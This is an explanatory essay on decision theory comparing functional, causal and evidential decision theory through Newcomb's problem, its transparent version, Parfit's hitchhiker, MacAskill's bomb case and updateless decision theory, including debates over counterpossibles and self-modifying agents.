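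In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines either a universe without atoms or electrons, or one in which every statement is true. Neither world contains a predictor who leaves a box empty. He regards FDT as more "a promissory note" than a decision theory until someone explains which changes the agent should imagine.

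Another difficulty is that Fiona presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes that her procedure returns "two boxes", but those axioms entail that it returns "one box". She is then certain of premises while rejecting what they entail, which the laws of probability forbid. Schwarz also asks whether FDT would answer other problems differently if it answered this one differently. If so, Fiona might choose how many boxes to take because of the benefits of a different choice in another problem.

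Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of these suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They wanted to define a general operation that makes a mathematical sentence true and adjusts everything else to fit, but they didn't know how, so their formula takes the graph G as given. Pearl developed methods for discovering causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody had comparable methods for the other arrows that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares think finding such methods is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Levinstein and Soares also concede that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles.

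Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the problem is hopeless. Mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that nobody has proved. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, was still unproved when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper. People could discuss what would follow if it were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial was presumably a contradiction. Fiona's question is also much narrower than "what if arithmetic were different?", since she only has to ask how the predictor's forecast would differ if her reasoning reached the opposite conclusion. People do something like this whenever they notice that someone is trying to predict them.

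The comparison with unproved conjectures works well for an agent who is still deliberating. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes her position simply. Let f be her decision procedure and x her problem, and suppose that in fact f(x) = b. While she is working out the answer, she doesn't know this, and she considers what would happen if f(x) = c, which may be true for all she knows. The comparison is less helpful once she has nearly finished. In the reply to the switching objection, Fiona was already almost certain that her procedure returns "one box". Supposing that it returns "two boxes" is then more like supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false after someone has proved it than like exploring an open conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the comparison with Fermat's last theorem themselves.

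Topper thinks that CDT has the same problem, as does every deterministic chooser, since weighing an option she will reject means asking "what if f(x) = c?" when f(x) = b. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which they liken to imagining a working calculator displaying 3159 when the sum is still 7336. Schwarz denies that CDT involves this. He says that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we consider a scenario in which your decision function recommends one box.

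Schwarz's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, because impossible suppositions are mainly a problem for FDT. An act is an event at a particular time and place, and it could have gone differently without any change to mathematics. Even a calculator could display 3159, because calculators break. One can still object that a CDT agent imagines the predictor failing exactly when she chooses, but that objection concerns the supposition's relevance rather than its possibility.

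FDT may be able to avoid supposing something impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that "my decision procedure" has two readings, just as "the number of planets" does. The number eight could not have been nine, but there could have been nine planets. Similarly, the particular function that Fiona runs could not have had a different output, but she could have run a different function. If she supposes only that *whatever procedure she has* recommends two boxes, she supposes nothing impossible. Schwarz had wondered why FDT's defenders didn't say this in the first place.

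Kocurek, who favors CDT himself, thinks most people need this second reading anyway, because they don't know exactly which function describes their decisions. The impossible supposition arises only for an agent who is certain which function she runs and would remain certain whatever its output. Few humans are like that, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be, and Kocurek notes that FDT's defenders originally had such agents in mind.

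Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant in which the agent asks how she would fare with a different function. They decided that it didn't help, because the predictor forecasts the function she really has, so she would still have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like another. This is a problem if the predictor's model stays fixed while the agent changes. But if Fiona had had a different procedure all along, a predictor who examined her would have modelled that one instead. The variant is harder to apply to her twin, who has a separate mind, because it isn't obvious that the twin would have reasoned differently if Fiona had. Kocurek's reading also brings FDT closer to the theories of Gauthier and Fisher, in which the agent compares ways she might be. Schwarz had already complained that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored this resemblance.

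Kocurek thinks the impossible supposition is manageable for agents who do know their own function. He distinguishes "not" as the agent uses it inside her supposition from "not" as we use it to state the laws of probability. Someone can assign coherent probabilities to the sentences that a logician with unusual views would accept, without sharing those views. Similarly, Fiona can explore what would hold if her words, such as "6288 + 1048", had a different interpretation, while her probabilities obey the ordinary laws. This answers the worry about incoherence, but it doesn't settle which reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek admits that in this sense the problem "lingers".

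*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* does without counterpossibles. Its agent first calculates the value of the choice that CDT recommends. She then looks for a process that matches her own decision-making, using ordinary evidence such as a program's code or its outputs on many inputs. If she finds one that she could profit from, she treats her choice as also setting that process's output, and weights the result by the probability m that the match is real. If she would otherwise expect the closed box to be empty, one-boxing is worth about $1,000,000 × m and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so she takes one box if m is greater than one in a thousand. If she finds no match, as in the smoking lesion problem, she does what CDT recommends.

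The post's answer to Schwarz's round square is that the agent should stop reasoning before she reaches a contradiction. Any supposition about a choice she won't make will lead to one if she pursues it long enough, so she follows fixed rules that limit what she may infer. People probably do something similar when they think about being predicted. But her verdicts then depend on where the rules make her stop, and the post concedes that a predictor could exploit this, for instance by rewarding her for choosing her second-best option.

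## How choosing one box differs from being committed to it

Nadia bound herself on Monday to take one box. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT), had never heard of the predictor before Friday and decided what to do only when she reached the boxes. Both take just the closed box and very probably get a million dollars. Two-boxers approve of Nadia's only decision, which was to bind herself, but they think Fiona should have taken both boxes and gained another thousand dollars.

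| | Nadia, bound to one box | Fiona, reasoning from her modelled procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When does she settle the matter? | Before the forecast | At the boxes |
| Does she need notice? | Yes | No |
| What can she still decide at the boxes? | Nothing | How many boxes to take |
| What if she reconsiders? | It makes no difference | She may choose differently if she has learned something relevant |
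| Which forecasts can she profit from? | Later ones that detect the binding | Earlier or later ones that model her procedure |

Suppose Fiona and Nadia both hear on Friday morning that the scanner broke on Wednesday and that the predictor tossed a coin instead. Fiona now takes both boxes, because the contents of the closed box don't depend on how she reasons. The friend collecting Nadia's box has an irrevocable order, so the friend leaves the thousand behind. Nadia could have written an exception for broken scanners into the order. Meacham allows for partial binding of this kind, which fixes what an agent does in some situations and leaves the rest open. But Nadia could only have included the exceptions she thought of on Monday.

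Being free to reconsider doesn't put Fiona at a disadvantage if the predictor works, because it has modelled any second thoughts too. She can also benefit from predictions that no commitment could influence, such as one made before she was born, if the predictor somehow anticipated how she would reason.

Nadia sometimes does better than Fiona, though. If the predictor can't read minds and fills the box only for people who have lodged an irrevocable order with a notary, Nadia gets the million. Fiona has lodged nothing, so she finds an empty box and takes the thousand. She would have gone to the notary too if she had known in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents have no need for binding commitments, but that is true only when other people can tell how an agent reasons. An FDT agent still needs a contract if that is the only thing other people can check.

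### Scanned on Monday and again on Wednesday

The two approaches come apart most clearly when an agent gets the chance to change her own rule halfway through a series of predictions.

Petra follows CDT. On Monday, a predictor scans her without her knowledge, then either fills the closed box in a Newcomb problem or leaves it empty. On Tuesday, she learns about this and that another predictor will scan her on Wednesday for a second problem with the same payoffs. She will choose in both problems on Friday. Each predictor correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. On Tuesday, Petra can also rewrite the rule she will choose by on Friday, which people can't easily do.

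A rewrite comes too late to affect Monday's scan but in time to affect Wednesday's. So under CDT, she should adopt a rule of taking both boxes in the first problem and one box in the second. She can expect $11,000 from the first and $990,000 from the second, or $1,001,000 in all. In her place, Fiona would keep her own rule, take one box both times and expect $1,980,000.

Petra could copy Fiona by rewriting herself to take one box in both problems. Her reason for not doing so appears in the middle column:

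| Rule she follows on Friday | Its value by CDT on Tuesday | Average winnings of agents who follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both boxes in both problems | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| One box in the second problem only | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box in both problems | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 |

In the first problem, CDT holds her 1% chance of a full box fixed, so one-boxing is worth $1,000 less to her than two-boxing. The averages in the last column differ because Monday's predictor forecast her final choice, including the effect of any change she might make to herself on Tuesday. If an agent adopts the third rule, her box has very probably been full since Monday.

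Petra would pay up to $979,000 for the second rule, and then up to $1,000 to stop anyone from changing it into the third, even though followers of the third rule end up with nearly twice as much. On Friday she faces two pairs of boxes that differ only in the date of a scan, and she treats them differently. A causal decision theorist can defend this, since the date determines whether anything she did on Tuesday could have helped. The date doesn't matter to Fiona, because both predictors modelled the same procedure.

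An agent who follows EDT also takes one box both times and averages $1,980,000, as long as the boxes stay closed. The example is therefore awkward for CDT but doesn't support FDT over EDT.

### Theories that advise their own replacement

Petra's rewrite is an instance of a general result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that if an agent could adopt any rule at time *t*, CDT would have her switch to doing whatever causal reasoning at *t* would have had her do. The new rule does well in every Newcomb problem that begins after *t*, but as badly as before in problems that began earlier.

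They also describe an agent who will be copied and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against her copy. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends that she rewrite herself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. If she gets her first chance to do so only after the copying, CDT recommends against it, because her rewrite can no longer affect the copy. The recommendation changes even though she wants the same things at both times and the copy would still match whatever she does.

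Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that, in a variation where a programmer can alter one of the two players after the copying, the programmer should make that player defect, because the other player won't be changed in the same way. An outside change makes the players differ, whereas a decision that both reach by the same reasoning doesn't.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a rule that fails only in problems that began in the agent's past can still do harm, because anyone who has the agent's original program can put the agent into such a problem. In their example, a researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system and has written a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each. Once the virus is released, only a $100 million payment from the system can stop it. The researcher uses the old code to predict whether the system would pay, and will release the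 virus only if confident that it would. The system has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

The system would do better to accept a rewrite that makes it refuse to pay, because the researcher could predict from its old code that it would accept. Under CDT, though, the rewrite can't change the old code or the prediction based on it, and once the virus is out, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the system turns down the rewrite. If it were certain that the blackmail was coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since refusing the blackmail would cost it an extra $50 million.

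The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a decision rule *self-recommending* when it recommends its own adoption. Meacham points out that even a good rule sometimes fails this test. Suppose you know that a coin landed heads but will forget this before you can bet on it. You would now prefer your later self to follow the rule "always bet on heads" instead of betting on her beliefs. This is a reason to distrust your memory, but it doesn't count against betting on one's beliefs. Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their goals or break their own rule. CDT still fails the test, for example in the case of Eve and the apple, although it passes if the agent can bind herself.

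Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory that advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They report that Burgess and Joyce accept the inconsistency and regard it as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that no theory recommends itself in every situation. If a mind reader paid a million dollars to people who follow EDT, for example, an FDT agent would have a reason to switch to EDT. They claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable when an agent's payoff depends solely on her behavior in the problem at hand.

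This seems to make self-replacement weaker evidence against CDT than it first appears. Petra decides to rewrite herself on causal grounds, and the rewrite brings her the money she expected. She would rewrite herself just as readily for a predictor who paid people to prefer odd numbers, and nobody would infer that odd numbers are better. A causal theorist can therefore deny that Petra is admitting an error by rewriting herself. But a designer who thinks CDT handles Newcomb problems badly can't build a CDT agent and rely on it to repair itself, because it will repair only what it can still causally affect.

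Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the philosopher Frank Arntzenius on this point, but his argument concerns a different kind of consistency and favors CDT in Newcomb's problem. In *No Regrets* (2007), Arntzenius proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision.

In Arntzenius's example, a woman named Mary plays with $10 in place of the million and $1 in place of the thousand, against a predictor who is right 90% of the time. She types her choice into a computer, and an hour later someone will read it and pay her. In the meantime she sees what is in the boxes, and she is no longer quite sure what she typed. If Mary follows EDT, she typed "one box", because its expected payoff was $9, against $2 for "both". Once she sees the contents, whatever they are, she hopes that she typed "both", which would get her a dollar more. She knew all along that she would end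 up hoping this. A causal decision theorist would have typed "both" and stayed glad of it, because new information can change only how likely she thinks a full box is, and her choice never depended on that.

Arntzenius asks whether more information would change how an agent ranks the same acts, while Soares and Fallenstein ask whether she would install a different rule if she could. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would install a different rule, but more information wouldn't change her ranking. So the fact that Petra rewrites herself on Tuesday doesn't mean she will regret anything on Friday. Arntzenius does think CDT leads to regret in cases where deciding on an act is evidence that the act will do harm, and he amends the theory to deal with them.

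### Acting as if committed

Everyone agrees that Nadia was right to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares use this in their "argument from precommitment", which says that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. They make the argument about the transparent version of the problem, but it applies equally to closed boxes. An agent who behaves the same way without binding itself avoids the foresight and possible expense that binding requires.

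A causal decision theorist will deny that the benefits of committing yourself are a reason to act as if committed when you aren't. Nadia's commitment helped her because the scanner detected it on Wednesday. If she hadn't committed herself, imitating a committed person on Friday would not have changed what the scanner had found. Similarly, it is worth getting vaccinated before a trip to the tropics, but that doesn't mean an unvaccinated traveler should act as if she were vaccinated.

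A defender of FDT can answer that Newcomb's predictor, unlike mosquitoes, forecasts behavior. Nadia's commitment affects the prediction only because it determines what she will take. The scanner detects what her decision procedure would produce at the boxes, so if an unbound agent's reasoning would end in one-boxing, the scanner detects that as reliably as it would detect a contract.

The causal theorist can accept this description of the scanner and still object to the word "predictably" in the argument. The word combines a fact about Wednesday, that the scanner could foresee one-boxing, with an act on Friday. The fact is very valuable, and the act costs a thousand dollars. Binding herself on Monday would bring about both, but on Friday an agent can bring about only the act. FDT's defenders deny that she should separate the two, since both follow from the output of the procedure she is now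 running. The argument therefore works only for someone who already thinks about choices that way. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on it to make their case, and say it is persuasive because agents who behave as if bound end up richer.

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) challenges functional decision theory's case for one-boxing without a commitment. FDT requires the agent to suppose that her decision procedure had reached a different conclusion, but jessicata argues that there is no well-defined fact about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares had called this difficulty technical rather than philosophical. If jessicata is right, FDT can't be used to work out what an agent who hasn't committed gains by one-boxing. The case for making a real commitment would be unaffected, because it relies only on ordinary cause and effect.

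On Friday, Fiona uses the decision procedure she already has rather than choosing a new one, and she doesn't know what it will conclude until it has finished. This answers a more common suspicion, that FDT's defenders have assumed a commitment without saying so. On that view, if Fiona was a one-boxer before the scan, she is lucky, and if she wasn't, it is too late to become one.

The suspicion is harder to dismiss for a lifelong two-boxer who reads about FDT in the queue for the boxes and wonders whether to convert. She is confident that the scanner identified her as a two-boxer and that her box is empty. FDT's defenders can reply, as in the case of Nadia and Lewis's paper, that a good predictor would have foreseen her change of mind. That reply is fair if the predictor's model included what she would read on Friday. If the model only recorded what she believed on Wednesday, converting will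 cost her a thousand dollars.

### Keeping faith with a past self

A July 2026 proposal would settle the dispute by treating FDT and its relatives as part of "commitment theory" rather than as theories of which act is rational. Commitment theory studies what an agent would have done well to commit herself to. On this view, the agent makes one very general commitment, as early as she can, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do. When she reaches the boxes, she leaves the thousand behind out of something like loyalty to her past self.

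The proposal lets two-boxers say that one-boxing is irrational, that nothing done on Friday affects Wednesday, and that decision theory is about what to do on Friday. FDT's defenders keep nearly all their practical advice, including the advice to take one box, but give up the claim that Fiona chooses correctly by the ordinary standard of getting what she wants. One critic objected that this concedes the point too early, before anyone has ruled out an account on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. The proposal's author ultimately prefers FDT's stronger claim and offers the new framing mainly to people who find that claim absurd.

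The general commitment could work in two obvious ways. It might bind the agent outright, in which case she is in Nadia's position and decides nothing at the boxes. Or it might make her start to care about keeping her word to herself. The proposal compares the commitment to telling yourself at night to get up early, which often does get people out of bed. But if breaking her word would bother her more than losing a thousand dollars, she now most wants to one-box, and CDT recommends it too. Her new concern has the same effect as the contract under which Nadia would forfeit $5,000 for taking both boxes. Either way, the agent doesn't leave the thousand dollars behind for Fiona's reason.

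The proposal is also wrong to treat the general commitment as obviously good to make on the grounds that, by definition, it covers only what it would have been good to commit to. If Petra commits on Tuesday to do whatever it would have been good to commit to *before Monday*, her commitment includes one-boxing in the first problem. By causal reasoning, this costs her a thousand dollars, so she should prefer a narrower commitment that covers only later predictions. The instruction "Act as you would have committed yourself to act" is incomplete unless it specifies when the imagined commitment takes place and how to work out its effects.

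Schwarz's objection to binding oneself as a precaution applies here too. In his Newcomb's Revenge problem, a demon fills the closed box for people who *would* take both boxes in the original problem and leaves it empty for people who would take one. Everybody, including Fiona, takes both of the demon's boxes, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. A reader replied that people who reward trustworthiness are common and vengeful demons are not. That seems right about everyday life, but it means the commitment's value depends on evidence and isn't true by definition.

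An agent who never made any commitment, general or particular, and first hears of the predictor at the boxes has nothing to be loyal to, so loyalty can't give her a reason to take one box. Even if she would have committed to one box given the chance, that doesn't oblige her to take it now. Similarly, if a neighbor tells you that you would have promised him your ladder had he asked last week, you may decide to lend it, but you aren't breaking a promise if you don't. A commitment she never made also left no trace for the scanner to find.

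Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't require a commitment the agent never made to bind her. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act", but this describes the agents' choices without giving their reason for them. Fiona, who follows FDT, takes one box because she thinks the predictor modelled the reasoning she is now carrying out. Asking what she would have committed to is a convenient way to find the answer, but she would make the same choice without asking. Someone who rejects her view of the predictor can still make real commitments and benefit from them, but has no reason to honor commitments she never made.

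## What to do when the boxes can be seen to be full or empty

Fiona left the thousand dollars behind while the other box was still closed. Suppose instead that both boxes are open, so she can see the thousand in one and either a million or nothing in the other. The predictor made its forecast days ago. Greene traces this transparent version of the problem to Gibbard and Harper (1981), whose subject takes out the contents of the closed box and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Drescher (2006).

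A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see inside them. An EDT agent also takes both when she can see inside, because her choice is then no longer evidence about whether the million is there. A competent predictor foresees this, so both agents nearly always find an empty box and leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think taking both is rational here. Greene reports that Arntzenius calls people who would leave the thousand when they can see the million "insane".

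### If you would take both after looking

Two-boxers can use the case of open boxes to argue for taking both boxes when they are closed. If someone would take both whether she saw the million or nothing, she might as well take both without looking. The example of the well-informed bank teller illustrated the same argument.

The argument is awkward for EDT agents, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who also favor one box, use a version of it against EDT. They call it a commonplace of economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent does expect this, so she would pay heavily for a blindfold, as Wells calculated. She can defend the blindfold as good value, since people who wear it do leave richer, but she is paying to avoid learning a truth that she would act on sensibly by her own standards. The blindfold also works only against a predictor who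 forecasts her actual choice. If the predictor instead forecasts what she would do on seeing the million, it will expect her to take both boxes and has probably left the box empty whether she looks or not.

The two-boxer's argument doesn't work against Fiona, because it needs a single choice that she would make whatever she saw. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, she takes one box if she sees the million and both if she doesn't. She also has no use for a blindfold. But to avoid the argument, she has to leave a thousand dollars behind when she can already see the million.

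### Which choice the predictor forecasts

With a closed box, the predictor has only one situation to consider. When the boxes are open, what the agent sees depends on the forecast, and what she does may depend on what she sees. A contrary agent could decide to take both boxes if she sees the million and only the empty box if she doesn't. If the predictor fills the box whenever it expects her to take only that box, every forecast will be wrong. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defense of FDT, remarks that the transparent version is designed to avoid this problem by having the predictor forecast what she would do in one particular situation, whether or not it occurs.

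In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor puts in the million if it expects her to leave the thousand on seeing a *full* box. Call this the full-box rule. A different predictor might put in the million if it expects her to leave the thousand on seeing an *empty* box, which we can call the empty-box rule. Under either rule she has four possible policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about the situation it considers, the policies are worth these amounts on average:

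| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box whatever she sees | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Both whatever she sees | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Take the policy "one if full, both if empty". Under the full-box rule, the predictor nearly always foresees that she would leave the thousand beside the million, and fills the box. One time in a hundred it makes a mistake, and she finds an empty box and takes the thousand:

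0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

The same policy does badly under the empty-box rule, because that predictor pays only people who would leave the thousand beside an empty box, and she wouldn't. The best policy there is the reverse, "both if full, one if empty". She nearly always finds the million, takes the thousand as well, and goes home with nothing in the one case in a hundred where the predictor gets her wrong:

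0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,990

Someone who takes both whatever she sees gets the million only through the predictor's mistakes, and the rule makes no difference to her:

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares consider only the full-box rule. They write q for Fiona's own probability that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Leaving the thousand when the box is full is worth $990,000 + $10q to her, and taking it is worth $10,010 + $990q. (Their paper garbles the second total.) Leaving it is worth more for any q, so she needn't be sure what she would do if the box were empty. They note that the correct value of q is 1, because she would take both. Leaving the thousand is then worth $990,010, compared with $990,000 when the box was closed, so being able to look is worth $10 to her.

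The policy table describes what it would be good to have decided in advance. Fiona uses it while she is looking at the million, and she can do so because of how FDT treats observations. A CDT agent adds what she has seen to her beliefs and then compares her acts. Fiona's observation instead tells her *which* output of her procedure she is now setting. In the notation used for the closed box:

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), the box is full)

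FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a))

The second line doesn't hold the full box fixed. When Fiona supposes that her procedure returns "both" for a full box, she imagines a predictor who worked this out and left the box empty. In that scenario she is probably looking at an empty box, though she knows the box in front of her is full. Schwarz points out that this differs greatly from the usual way of weighing an act, which is to ask what would happen if one did it. In some problems, FDT requires the agent to rate an act entirely by scenarios in which she never performs it.

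### The thousand beside an empty box

Critics of one-boxing often raise the case of an agent who can see that the box is empty and still takes only that box, leaving the thousand dollars behind. They say that her tendency to one-box may have been worth having, but that it has failed on this occasion, and that nobody could call her choice a good one, however firmly she had committed herself. An agent who really bound herself, like Nadia, has no choice left to assess, but Fiona does.

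Under the full-box rule, Fiona agrees with the critic and takes the thousand when she sees an empty box. The predictor never considered what she would do in that case, so taking the money loses her nothing in any scenario. Schwarz writes that people fare better by following CDT than by following FDT, whether they see a million or nothing. His demon rewards people it expects to "one-box", but he doesn't specify what they see in the scenario it predicts. On Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, his claim about the empty box is wrong, because CDT and FDT agents both take the thousand. Someone who left it there because of a vow to one-box would have misunderstood what the predictor rewards, and would be $10 worse off on average.

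The objection is much harder to answer under the empty-box rule, where the best policy includes leaving the thousand beside an empty box. Compared with taking both boxes whatever she sees, Fiona's policy gives up $1,000 in one case out of a hundred, an average cost of $10, and raises the chance of a million from 1% to 99%, an average gain of $980,000. But when Fiona sees an empty box, she gets none of that gain, and she turns down $1,000 knowing for certain that she will get nothing instead.

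Fiona can't blame bad luck for leaving with nothing, as a one-boxer with a closed box could, because she sees that the box is empty before she chooses. Her only defense is the one she would give if the box were full, that the predictor modelled the reasoning she is carrying out now and that this reasoning should end in whichever choice does best across everything that depends on it. A two-boxer who rejected this argument when the box was full has no reason to accept it now, but a one-boxer who found it convincing when it led to a million can't drop it just because it now leads to nothing.

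### Parfit's hitchhiker

Defenders of FDT have a more sympathetic example, taken from Parfit. A traveler is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will give the driver $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't make her pay once they get there, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares treat being left to die as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

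Once the traveler has arrived, she keeps her money under CDT, because paying can't get her out of a desert she has already left. She keeps it under EDT too, because she already knows that she is safe. A traveler who follows and understands either theory knows in advance that she won't pay, so she can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her behind. Fiona would pay, so she can truthfully say that she will, and she very probably survives.

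This is the transparent version under the full-box rule, with the city in place of the full box. Suppose the driver rescues 99% of people who would pay and 1% of people who wouldn't. The expected losses are:

would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

would not pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

In Newcomb terms, a rescued traveler who keeps her money has $1,001,000. Subtracting each loss from that gives $990,010 and $11,000, the table's figures for "one if full, both if empty" and for always taking both. Yet many people who would take both boxes feel that the traveler should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible. The box story draws attention to the money left behind, while the desert story draws attention to dying, and refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved the traveler's life.

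The last of these differences weakens the example as evidence for FDT. A traveler who cares about keeping her word, or about the driver, has an ordinary reason to pay, and CDT allows for it. Schwarz argues more generally that one could design successful agents by making them care about others, without changing their decision theory. Such a traveler would pay the driver but still take both boxes, because she owes nobody for the million. To test FDT, we have to imagine a traveler who cares only about her life and her money, and it's less obvious that she makes a mistake if she doesn't pay once she reaches town.

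A reader of Schwarz's post proposed a version that removes both the desert and the gratitude, and Schwarz tidied it up. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She has no hold over him, but she convinces him that on Monday she had been reading about FDT and worked out that it would tell him to return the $9. This amused her so much that she gave him $20. Otherwise she would have given him only $10. Under FDT, Fred reasons that he has $11 if he returns the money and $10 if he keeps it, so he should return it, even though he already has $20 in his wallet.

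Most people will feel little temptation to hand over the $9. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the intuition in favor of taking both boxes because, they say, it's hard to put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on framing. Fred's case gives an equally good reason to discount the intuition in favor of paying the driver.

### MacAskill's bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which following FDT kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to see which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and put nothing in either box if it predicted she would take Left. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It also left a note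 saying that it had predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, is otherwise happy, and will never be predicted again.

Under CDT and EDT she pays the $100 and lives. MacAskill argues that under FDT she must take Left, because if her procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. He thinks this breaks *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle that he thinks should constrain any decision theory: someone who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would bring her, should choose the act that brings her the most. Expected utility is a tool for uncertainty, and she has none. One objection is that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would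 serve just as well.

Wei Dai, who developed a close relative of FDT, asked in a comment on MacAskill's post what the *simulated* agent sees. If she sees no bomb in Left, she obviously takes Left, and so would the real agent in her place. In that case, if the real agent does see a bomb, the predictor must have made its one mistake in a trillion trillion, and she should take Right. FDT agrees, because the policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is" does best. This policy corresponds to the full-box rule, under which Fiona takes the thousand when she finds an empty box. The difficulty arises only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. The predictor then rewards a willingness to choose badly in the situation she hopes to avoid, as it does under the empty-box rule.

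The note causes a similar problem, as a commenter on the 2025 defense showed. Without notes, the agent has just two policies, Left and Right. If she might find no note, a note that reads "Left" or a note that reads "Right", she has eight. One of them is to do the opposite of what any note predicts. If she follows that policy, a predictor that regularly left truthful notes would regularly be wrong, which contradicts its record. So either truthful notes must be extraordinarily rare, or the forecast must concern something other than her actual choice. The commenter concludes that an FDT agent should take Right on most ways of filling in the details. The commenter also argues that MacAskill applied FDT to a problem without a note, then blamed FDT for the result in a problem with a note.

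These replies show that MacAskill's story is underspecified, but they don't rescue FDT, because anyone can specify it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), the proposal that treats leaving the thousand as loyalty to a past self, does so. In its version there is no note. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and puts one there only if it expects her to take Right. She sees a bomb. (Right now contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, in place of the $100 charge.)

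With the original $100, an agent whose policy is to take Right even when she sees a bomb almost always pays $100. An agent whose policy is to take Left has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death and otherwise pays nothing. Taking Left is the better policy unless she considers burning to death worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. This result depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. If it erred once in a hundred times, taking Left would mean accepting a 1% risk of burning to death to save $100, and Fiona would take Right like everybody else.

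*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that an agent who takes Left doesn't know for certain that she will burn, because she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Another commenter answered that a predictor might analyze her brain without simulating anybody, in which case FDT would still favor Left but she would have no such doubt. A defense of Left in that case has to explain why someone who knows the bomb is there should reason as though it might not be.

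### Judging by the odds before she looked

Abram Demski, who commented on drafts of MacAskill's critique, gives such an explanation. It uses *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Dai developed and which Demski considers a clearer illustration of what FDT is meant to do. Like an agent who follows Meacham's cohesive theory, a UDT agent scores whole policies by the probabilities she held before she observed anything, then does what the best policy prescribes for what she has observed. Her observations don't remove any outcomes from the calculation, so the trillion trillion cases without a bomb still count after she sees a bomb.

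MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He says that, judged by her earlier probabilities, she should order avocado. Demski replies that her earlier self would have chosen the policy of ordering whichever she turned out to like more, so she should order hummus. In ordinary cases, scoring policies in advance gives the same answer as updating on the evidence. The answers differ only if what she would do after one observation affects what happens when she observes something else, as it does when a predictor is involved.

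The reply answers the sandwich example. For the bomb, Demski compares the agent to a gambler who accepted a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. The bet was rational even though it lost. But unlike the gambler, the agent still has a decision to make. A closer parallel would be someone who has lost a bet and could leave the casino without paying. Whether the bet was wise doesn't settle whether she has a reason to pay, unless she values honoring it for its own sake. In Bomb, the agent may never have placed a bet if she first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes.

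Demski's other description of the disagreement, in terms of game theory, is more helpful. In these terms, the problem is a one-player game with several stages, and Fiona's policy is the best strategy for the game as a whole. CDT also requires the strategy to be the best one from each later stage onwards. In most one-player games, a strategy that is best overall can meet this requirement too. But when a predictor responds to what she would do at a later stage, meeting it can lower her expected payoff for the whole game. Guaranteed Payoffs is the same requirement applied to a final stage at which she knows everything, so a defender of UDT will see it as part of the dispute.

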